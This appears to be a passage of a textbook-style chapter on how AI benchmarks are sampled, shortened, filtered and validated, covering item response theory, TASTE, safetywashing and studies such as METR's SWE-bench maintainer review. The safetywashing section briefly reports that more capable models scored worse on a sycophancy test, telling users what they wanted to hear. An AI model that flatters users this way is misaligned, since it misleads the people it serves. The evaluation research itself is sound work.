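Every method here for generalising beyond the tested items assumes that those items resemble a random draw from the population of interest, at least within each category. Miller acknowledges this, describing the population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". But most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used no random sampling. When experts handpick questions, the formula for generalized accuracy estimates performance on an imaginary population of questions that the same experts might have picked in the same way. The estimate does not account for the error introduced when experts favour some kinds of question over others.

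Reweighting cannot always correct this. When Qiu drew all 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single project, only three of the twelve projects had enough tasks. The other nine could not be selected, so no weighting of the 40 results could give an unbiased estimate for the whole benchmark.

An evaluator with a handpicked benchmark can honestly report only accuracy on that benchmark, with a narrower margin that doesn't cover other questions. To estimate accuracy on real work, the evaluator needs at least a small random sample of that work. Even 100 tasks drawn at random from a real archive would give a margin of about 10 points, which is wide but would still have clearly revealed the 32-point gap in the expense example.

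## Does choosing hard or informative questions distort what is measured?

A random sample of real work can waste much of an evaluator's budget. If every leading model gets the same 90 of 100 sampled tasks right, only the other ten can help distinguish them. Benchmark builders therefore often keep the questions that separate models and drop the easy, redundant or noisy ones. Trace2Eval, for example, used rules to remove trivial edits and simple lookups from a log of real requests.

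Researchers who infer abilities from scores see choosing hard or informative questions as a way to get more precision from each one, while those who draw tests from real work see it as making the sample less representative of that work. Both can be right, because the selected questions can give a better estimate of a model's ability but a worse estimate of how often it would succeed at work.

### Which items are most informative

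In item response theory, an item's information measures how much one answer adds to the precision of an ability estimate. If $P$ is the model's chance of success and $a$ is the item's slope, then

$$I = a^2 P (1 - P)$$

An item's information is highest when $P$, the model's chance of answering correctly, is 50 percent, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. With a slope of 1, the information is then 0.25. An item that the model gets right 99 percent of the time has about 0.01, so it takes about 25 such items to match one at the model's level. Items that the model almost always fails are just as uninformative.

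The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information across items. A hundred well-matched items give a standard error of 0.2 units of ability, compared with 0.46 for a hundred items with a 95 percent chance of success.

The most informative items differ from model to model, so some evaluators use adaptive testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another textbook chapter, describes a program that picks the most informative item for its current estimate of the model's ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. This requires the items' difficulties in advance, which come from other models' results.

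The percentage of correct answers means little on an adaptive test. Suppose a pool has 700 easy items, 200 medium ones and 100 hard ones, and a model gets 98, 50 and 5 percent of them right, for an accuracy of 79 percent on the whole pool. An adaptive test would mostly use the medium items, so the model would score about 50 percent, and so might a weaker model that received easier items. To recover the 79 percent, the evaluator has to use the model's estimated ability to predict its chance of answering each item in the pool correctly, then average those chances.

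That works only if one ability explains the results on all the items. Because the formula squares the slope, the program rarely picks items whose results do not follow general ability. Some of those items have wrong answer keys and should be removed, but others may test a separate skill. If results on a few questions about local tax law had little to do with models' general ability, an adaptive test would skip those questions, and a model that was very bad at tax law would not get a lower score for it.

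### How far evaluators have shortened tests

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) cut MMLU from about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects to 100. They used earlier models' results to estimate what each question requires, sorted the questions into 100 groups of similar ones, and kept one from each group, weighted by the group's share of the benchmark. Their best method also uses the item response formula to predict results on the questions a model was not given. The average error was about 2 points, even for models released after those used to fit the method. These models are now obsolete, but other researchers have since made similar cuts. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026) came close to the ability estimates from all of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with only 41 items.

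*tinyBenchmarks* uses weights to reproduce the full score, whereas *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) aimed to estimate ability. The researchers tested six models adaptively at many points during training, using question difficulties estimated from 102 other models. To check validity, they compared a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. They also measured how much scores fluctuated between successive points in training. Lower is better throughout the table.

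| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percent correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, choosing them adaptively halved the fluctuation but barely changed the rank error. Even with ten items, more than half of the improvement in rank error came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers. So choosing informative items mainly improved precision.

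It also avoided faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

Hard questions may not be informative. A fixed set of 1,848 hard questions drawn from MMLU had a rank error of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for the same number of questions chosen adaptively. Many of the models were still early in training, so most of the hard questions were probably too difficult to separate them.

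Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, selected whole subjects from MMLU. They define signal as the largest score difference between any two models of a given size, and noise as how much one model's score varies over the last steps of its training. Using only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a higher overall ratio than using all 57, and cut the error in predicting a larger model's score by 32 percent. That helps a developer who is choosing between two sets of training data. But an average over 16 subjects does not measure how much a model knows across all 57, and the ratio does not reflect which subjects matter to a user.

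The same team found a way to reduce noise without dropping any questions. They measured how well the model predicted a correct answer written by a person, rather than marking the model's own answer right or wrong. On GSM8K, this raised the share of small-model comparisons that agreed with the result at a larger size from 46 to 77 percent. However, the new score measures something slightly different from solving the problem.

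### Predicting a strong model's score from weaker models

All these methods learn from models that have already been tested, but the model evaluators most want to test is often better than any of those. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from a few items, using 19 benchmarks, in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They first fitted the methods on a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. Then they fitted them on the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

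| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| The *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from the old models how results on the chosen items relate to the full score. It is most accurate when the new models are similar to the old ones and least accurate when they are stronger. Using four times as many items hardly helps, because the learned relationship doesn't hold for the new models. The *tinyBenchmarks* method stayed much more accurate but no longer beat a plain average. Maia Polo and colleagues had warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause such errors.

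The correction in the last row works like the one for an unreliable judge, but it uses predictions from older models' results instead of the judge's grades. It stays reliable for stronger models because the tested items are a random sample. With 50 items, the correction beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though usually by a small margin.

Among similar models, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 points for a plain average of 100 random items. These results from Zhang and colleagues contradict their claim that a plain average with twice as many items beats every other method, even among similar models. The claim does hold for stronger models, so using more random items is the safer choice there.

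### Keeping only the questions that current models fail

Builders who want a hard benchmark often test their questions on existing models first. *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how the creators of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, tried each question on eight models and removed the 5,886 that most of the models answered correctly.

A stricter filter keeps only the questions a leading model gets wrong. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog essay, points out that this can make the first results misleading. Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the builder keeps the other 300. That model scores 0 percent on the benchmark at launch, but a new model that is no better could be expected to score 70 percent.

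That figure depends on two assumptions: the new model would also solve 70 percent of the original 1,000, and its success on a question has nothing to do with whether the old model solved it. The essay accepts that the second is unrealistic, since some questions are harder for every model. If both models have accuracy $p$ on the full pool and their results have a correlation of $r$, the new model's expected score on the filtered set is

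$$p(1 - r)$$

The next table also includes a model that really is better and would solve 80 percent of the full pool.

| Correlation with the old model's results | Equally good model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 49% |
| 0.76 | 17% | 33% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the better model scores 49 percent where the old model scored 0. But 35 of those 49 percentage points would have appeared without any progress, because the builder chose questions the old model got wrong.

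Part of this effect is luck. Suppose the old model always solves 600 of the questions, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. It would fail about 100 of those last 200 during filtering, so the benchmark would keep about 300 questions in all. On a second run, the same model would solve about 50 of them and score 17 percent. If the builder kept only the questions that the model failed in all five of five runs, only about six of the half-solved questions would remain, and the repeat score would fall to between 1 and 2 percent. The extra runs would not remove questions that happen to suit other models better than this one.

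Keeping only the questions that an old model failed can distort rankings as well as scores. The old model gets 0 percent, while an equally good rival gets 35 percent. Models that resemble the old one, such as others from the same developer, are also likely to rank too low because they tend to fail the same questions. Comparing two new models is fairer if they resemble the old one equally.

Filtering by failure also concentrates questions with wrong answers in the key, which adaptive testing tends to avoid. If 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a model that solves those questions correctly will appear to fail all 20. The filter keeps them, so their share of the benchmark rises from 2 percent to almost 7.

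### TASTE: harder tasks and more varied ones

Builders can also write new tasks instead of filtering old ones. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did this for τ²-Bench, in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The agent uses tools, such as one for looking up a booking and another for changing it, and passes if the company's database ends up in the right state.

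They define coverage by the sequence of tools in a correct solution. Two customers who want to cancel a flight may phrase it very differently, but if both need the same tools in the same order, the second adds no coverage. Authors usually write the customer's story first and then work out the sequence. TASTE starts from the sequence:

1. A program generates sequences, choosing each tool on the basis of the two before it. A language model judges whether each sequence could serve a realistic request, and the program learns from the verdicts. In the airline tests, 87 percent of its sequences were eventually plausible, compared with 7 percent of random ones.
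2. The program sorts 2,000 sequences into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks, and picks a central sequence from each.
3. A language model writes a request and database records to fit each sequence. An agent with partial hints then has to complete the task, to show that it is solvable.
4. Another model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vague or adding a similar flight with no free seats.

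For the airline, the 50 new tasks differ greatly from the 50 original ones.

| Airline tasks | Original | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tool calls | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Different sequences | 30 | 50 |
| Different pairs of consecutive tools | 20 | 133 |
| Average edit distance between sequences | 3.8 | 8.4 |

Longer sequences contain more pairs and take more edits to turn into one another, and the researchers set the range of lengths themselves. A better sign of variety is the number of distinct combinations of two to six tools as a share of all such combinations, counting repeats. This share rose from 0.37 to 0.78, even though longer sequences usually repeat combinations more often.

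The new tasks were also harder. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82 to 56 percent on airline tasks, from 87 to 55 percent on retail and from 94 to 61 percent on telecoms. The paper's abstract reports a drop to as low as 28 percent, but a task counts toward that figure only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts.

Most of the difficulty seems to come from the last step, not from the new sequences, which mainly add variety. On airline and retail tasks, that step alone cut success rates by 36 to 55 percent. Keren and colleagues also applied the method to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 88 percent of a set of original tasks, 86 percent of the new ones before the last step and 56 percent after it.

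TASTE covers more of what the tools allow, but nobody has shown that its tasks match what customers ask for. Each group supplies one task whatever its size, and the test relies on a language model's sense of what is plausible instead of a log of real calls. If most callers want something that takes two or three steps, a test whose tasks average 11 steps will contain few requests like theirs. In one of the harder airline tasks, the customer claims a false membership level, insists on paying with a card that is not on file and demands three times the compensation due. Such customers are useful for finding an agent's weaknesses, but the agent's score of 56 percent is not an estimate of how many real callers it would satisfy. The original benchmark can't provide that estimate either, because its authors wrote its tasks by hand.

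An airline could bring the test closer to its real mix of calls by matching a random sample of those calls to the nearest TASTE sequences and weighting each task by its number of matches. It would still have to write new tasks for any common requests that don't resemble an existing one.

### Measuring levels and rankings separately

A benchmark builder can keep one set of hard or adaptive items for ranking models and a separate random sample for estimating how often the models succeed. The main drawback is the extra work the second set requires. If an expert needs an hour to grade each answer, 300 extra items add 300 hours of grading for every model.

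An evaluator can often save resources by using a single set in which every item had a known chance of selection. From a pool of 700 easy items and 300 hard ones, for example, the evaluator could run all the hard items and a random tenth of the easy ones. As with the routine and disputed invoices, the evaluator must then weight the results to restore the true mix, so each easy item counts ten times.

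With such large weights, a single unexpected failure on an easy item lowers the estimate by a full point. Reweighting also requires every item to have some chance of selection, and the evaluator must record those chances. A builder who deletes all the easy items cannot correct for them later by reweighting. Builders who filter should therefore keep the rejected items and run each new model on a small random sample of them.

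## Do benchmarks agree closely enough that coverage matters little?

Testing models on many kinds of work is expensive, and most of that expense would be unnecessary if every benchmark ranked models in the same order. A firm could then choose a model for legal work using the cheapest test, even a set of school mathematics problems, and it would hardly matter that agent benchmarks contain so few legal tasks.

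There is good evidence that benchmarks tend to agree. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that runs every model under the same conditions. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component, a weighted sum of the scores, captured 79 percent of the variation.

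Other researchers have found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used older models, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covered only cybersecurity tests. The table also includes the train-before-test study by Zhang and colleagues, discussed below.

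| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

All five figures are higher than the 40 to 60 percent that Krakauer gives as typical for people's scores on mental tests. The common factor may partly reflect model size, as Kearns argues.

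Researchers disagree about how many other abilities the scores reflect. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 44 benchmarks, while Zhu's main analysis found one factor in 12 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends heavily on how much variation a factor must explain for the researcher to keep it.

A more useful test is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu took four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, including GDPval, and predicted each one from the other 11 benchmarks. Using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by about 4 percent of the variation in scores. The extra factors improved predictions with linear methods, which predicted best, but made them worse with methods based on decision trees. So the benchmarks probably measure more than one thing, but one factor provides most of the predictive power.

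### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose six invented models take three tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 84% | 40% |
| E | 82% | 82% | 41% |
| F | 84% | 80% | 42% |

Tests 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.995 because both clearly separate the weak models from the strong ones. But a buyer would choose among D, E and F, which the two tests rank in opposite orders.

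Tests 1 and 3 have a correlation of 1, yet model F gets 84 percent on test 1 and 42 percent on test 3. A firm that requires 80 percent accuracy would accept F based on test 1 and reject it based on test 3. Dividing every score on test 3 by ten would leave the correlation at 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores.

The first problem is serious at the correlations found in real data. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and their scores follow a bell curve. A model that leads another by two standard deviations on the first benchmark will lead on the second 97 percent of the time. If it leads by a fifth of a standard deviation on the first, it will lead on the second only 57 percent of the time.

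Krakauer notes that mixing old and new models inflates correlations, because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. When models are grouped by release period, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks falls from 92 percent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for models released from September 2024 onwards. But the last group has only four models, and four models with random scores on four unrelated tests would give about 60 percent on average. The 64 percent figure is therefore almost no evidence on whether the benchmarks agree less for newer models.

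Zhu's larger sample is more informative. Release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Much of the agreement therefore remains among models of the same age. These models can still range from small, cheap ones to the largest, so the 59.6 percent figure does not measure agreement among close rivals.

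### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks may also disagree because developers train their models for different tasks. If one developer trains on many science questions and another on many reading exercises, a science test and a reading test may rank their models differently, even if the models could have learned either task equally well.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this difference by fine-tuning every model (training it further on examples of a task) before testing it. They used 61 downloadable models and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions and then tested it on that benchmark's test questions, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

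They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76 percent of model pairs before the training and 88 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Across all the benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation rose from 70 to 86 percent.

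To check whether fine-tuning itself created the new order, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. Among models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning closely matched the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. So fine-tuning seems to have revealed differences that already existed. The match was much weaker, at 0.51, for models that had already learned to follow instructions.

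The result is most useful to a firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data. A firm that will use the model as delivered needs the ordinary ranking, because a model poorly prepared for the firm's work is weaker for that purpose. In ordinary rankings, two benchmarks still put roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders.

The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference that makes agreement easier. Most of the tests were multiple-choice. Some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily, and many newer benchmarks lack training data. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together without such data, using reinforcement learning instead.

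### BenchBrowser: finding what benchmarks contain

A firm that wants to know whether existing benchmarks cover its work could spend weeks reading their questions. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool for this purpose. It covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites and works in three steps:

1. The user describes a task, such as "write a function in Go", and a language model writes three sample questions for it in different formats.
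2. The tool retrieves the benchmark items closest in meaning to those samples.
3. A language model removes items that are obviously off topic.

Ten people with experience in language processing made 4,260 judgments of the tool's results across 71 uses. They scored each item 1 if it was relevant, 0.5 if it was partly relevant and 0 if it was irrelevant. The average was 0.96 for topics such as law, 0.80 for broad skills and 0.74 for everyday applications. These averages overstate the tool's performance, because people checked only the ten uses in each group on which a language model had rated it highest. The average for about 20 new uses suggested by practitioners was 0.70, which is a fairer measure. The judges often disagreed, mostly about whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant.

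The team then changed one detail of a task at a time and had a language model count how many of the items the tool found were fully relevant.

| "Write a function in ..." | Share of retrieved items that were relevant |
|---|---|
| Python | 87% |
| C++ | 74% |
| Rust | 48% |
| JavaScript | 35% |
| Java | 29% |
| Go | 10% |

These are shares of a short list of results, so they do not show how many Python items the benchmarks contain. But the list holds the closest matches the tool could find, and for Go, nine in ten were not fully relevant. A plain keyword search gave similar patterns across the 20 skills the team studied. The only dedicated coding benchmark listed in Diddee and colleagues' index is HumanEval, whose problems are all in Python, so other collections may cover Go much better.

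A shortage of Go questions affects a buyer's choice only if models rank differently in Go than in Python, which this comparison did not test. Diddee and colleagues tested whether rankings hold between two sets of items on the same subject. For each use that already had a dedicated benchmark, they ranked eight small models on that benchmark and on the items their tool retrieved. They also drew random samples from the dedicated benchmark, the same size as the retrieved set, to see how much having fewer items would change a ranking. They left out uses for which people had found the retrieved items mostly irrelevant.

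For some uses the two rankings agreed well, but for others they were partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the models that did best on a multiple-choice knowledge test ranked almost last on items from HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, such as a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism, and doing so may take little knowledge of the religion. Diddee and colleagues also found reversals where the scoring rules differed, or where one set tested knowledge of facts and the other tested the ability to apply them.

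The study compared only eight models, or 28 pairs, and rankings are less likely to agree when models are similar in size. It therefore cannot show how often rankings fail to carry over in general, but it does show that two sets of questions on the same subject can test different abilities.

### Why varied tests give less stable rankings

Adding more kinds of tasks to a benchmark improves its coverage but can make its overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, states that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions in every case.

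The theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average raw scores, but those have a similar problem. Suppose model A gets 90 percent on one task and 60 on another, and model B gets 80 and 75. B leads on average, with 77.5 to A's 75. If random answers replace the answer key for half of the second task's yes-or-no questions, A's expected score on that task falls to 55 and B's to 62.5. Each model is still better at the same task as before, but A now leads on average, with 72.5 to B's 71.25. If B had been better at both tasks, no amount of random noise in the answer keys could have changed the expected order.

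Zhang and Hardt define diversity as how much model rankings differ from task to task, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define sensitivity as the largest share of model pairs whose order a computer search could reverse by adding such noise.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores. The correlation was 0.61 across 11 benchmarks that combine rankings, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models.

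The search for the most damaging noise could randomise up to about 99 percent of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task from the average. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the search could reverse only 13 percent of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Sensitivity therefore mostly measures how much the ranking depends on the weight of each task. The weights hardly matter if the tasks agree, and one of the tasks might then have been enough. If the tasks disagree, the ranking depends on a choice of weights that readers can't see in a single list, and dropping tasks to make the ranking more stable would make that choice even harder to notice.

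### Safety tests that follow general capability

A safety benchmark should measure something that a capability benchmark does not. If its scores simply rise with general ability, it lacks discriminant validity, and a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first component of its results on 12 benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. They then set every safety test so that higher scores meant safer behaviour, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability scores. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

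| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
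| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed the models' capability. More capable models showed more knowledge of moral norms on ETHICS, but on the sycophancy test they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a test of moral knowledge could not stand in for a test of behaviour.

Calibration shows how the choice of scoring rule can cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and result, gives the first model a better (lower) score, 0.09 against 0.24, because it also rewards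 accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

A test with a high correlation may still measure safety, since a medical model that makes fewer mistakes may harm fewer patients. In such cases, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability will not solve. They also acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a test is good, since random scores would have one too. With 26 models, the 0.33 for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.6.

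A strong negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. WMDP is a knowledge test with its scores reversed, so for ordinary models it adds little to a capability score. It becomes useful when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because comparing the model before and after holds most of its other abilities constant.

These models are now old, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. More recent evidence suggests that dangerous abilities and safeguards still need separate tests. The cybersecurity tests in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* ranked ten models in nearly the same order, so a few of the tests might be enough to compare models' cybersecurity skill, but they don't measure safeguards. GLM-5.2, for example, came close to an American model in NIST's cyber tests but had weaker biological safeguards.

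### When a narrow test is enough

A narrow test is usually enough for drawing up a shortlist, but not for choosing among close rivals, and it is even less useful for judging whether a model reaches a fixed level of accuracy. A firm could run several models on both the narrow test and its own work, then use the relationship between the scores to predict the next model's accuracy on that work. It would have to keep checking that relationship, which may not hold for stronger models. For risks that depend on how a model behaves, such as sycophancy or weak safeguards, models that rank higher on capability can be worse, so evaluators need to test the behaviour itself.

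We don't yet know how much a buyer loses by choosing among closely matched models with a test that leaves out the buyer's own field. Zhu's predictions come close to answering this, but when Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in. Zhu says that leaving out all four at once would be a sharper test, but the study did not run it.

Researchers could settle more of this question by testing about 20 leading models, all released within the same six months, on a wide range of work that includes neglected fields such as law. For each field, they would pick the model that did best on the other fields and measure how far it falls short of the best model in that field. If the shortfall in law were usually less than a point, a buyer could choose a model for legal work without a legal test, but if it were ten points, the lack of legal tasks in benchmarks would matter a great deal.

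## Do higher scores predict better results in use?

Benchmarks could all rank models in the same order and still poorly predict which model will help a programmer or a patient. To find out, evaluators have to test criterion validity, which means choosing an outcome that matters in its own right, measuring it without the benchmark's questions or scoring program, and checking whether models with higher scores do better on it.

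All four views can be tested against results in use. People who draw tests from real work expect the score to be close to the success rate in use. Those who infer abilities from many benchmarks expect a combined estimate to predict outcomes better than a single benchmark. Those who rely on rankings expect only the order of the models to stay the same in use. Those who argue step by step from score to claim treat a failed prediction as evidence that the extrapolation step was wrong.

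### Why few studies settle the question

Some studies compare the results of several models. Others compare people who have a model with people who don't, which measures how much the model helps. If a high-scoring model doesn't help, then a high score doesn't guarantee a benefit, but a model with an even higher score might still help more.

Most studies also cover few models, so their estimates are imprecise. If scores and outcomes have a correlation of 0.7 across five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.98. With 20 models, it runs from about 0.37 to 0.87.

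Trials with people are slow, and their results can become outdated. Data collection for the Oxford medical study discussed below ended in October 2024, but the study was not published until February 2026, when the models it tested were already old. Users also learn what to ask for, so a later trial of the same model may produce better results.

Scores and outcomes may differ for at least four reasons. The scoring rule may be more lenient or stricter than the user's standard, the test may supply context that real work lacks, the person using the model may not use it effectively, or the model may succeed once but not every time. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one factor at a time.

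### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests. In real software projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they may reject a working repair because it is badly written or breaks something else. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, compared test results with maintainers' judgements of the same repairs. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025). They did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

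Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also showed them 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34 percent, for example, becomes 50 percent. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56 percent of tasks. The maintainers would have accepted about 21 percent, or just over 30 percent after the adjustment. METR puts the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate at 24 points.

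The 68 percent figure is based on only 47 human repairs, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR did not include in its own margins. With that error included, the gap could be roughly 16 to 32 points, which is still large.

The scores were also an imperfect guide to which model was better. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of 95 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its repairs. Much of the gain came from repairs that worked but had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, about as many as the best Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse. METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence because the difference largely disappears when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release.

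METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get feedback and revise. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check one specific solution, so the tests may reject other solutions that work. This was rare in METR's sample. For 27 tasks, the maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests, and they found a valid repair for only one task.

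### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies AI training data. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and the work includes 3D models, animations and architectural plans (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Half the projects took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work passes.

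When the Remote Labor Index (RLI) launched in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. On GDPval, the best model of that year matched or beat the expert in nearly half of comparisons. GPT-5, which researchers tested on both benchmarks, had an automation rate of 1.7 percent on the RLI.

The type of work probably explains the difference better than the length of the projects. Half of GDPval's tasks would take an expert less than four hours, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates on the RLI do not fall as projects get longer. Many RLI projects require software for 3D design, video or architecture, which agents still operate badly, while GDPval tasks involve making products such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The early successes on the RLI were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing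 and data retrieval. GDPval could therefore be more informative for a firm that needs reports, and the RLI for one that needs animations.

The best automation rate later rose to 15.8 percent, reached by Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) gives Anthropic's figures from November: 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These correspond to 99, 51 and 50 of the 240 projects, so the last two models differ by one project.

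Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could improve it. The early models would probably have scored higher with this support, and running one of them in the new set-up would show by how much.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's acceptance rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3 percent, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

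| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but its estimates for the new models were more than twice as high as theirs. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge that can't operate the design software would miss the difference. The result fits the fourth view because only the ranking carried over.

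### Work that arrives without instructions

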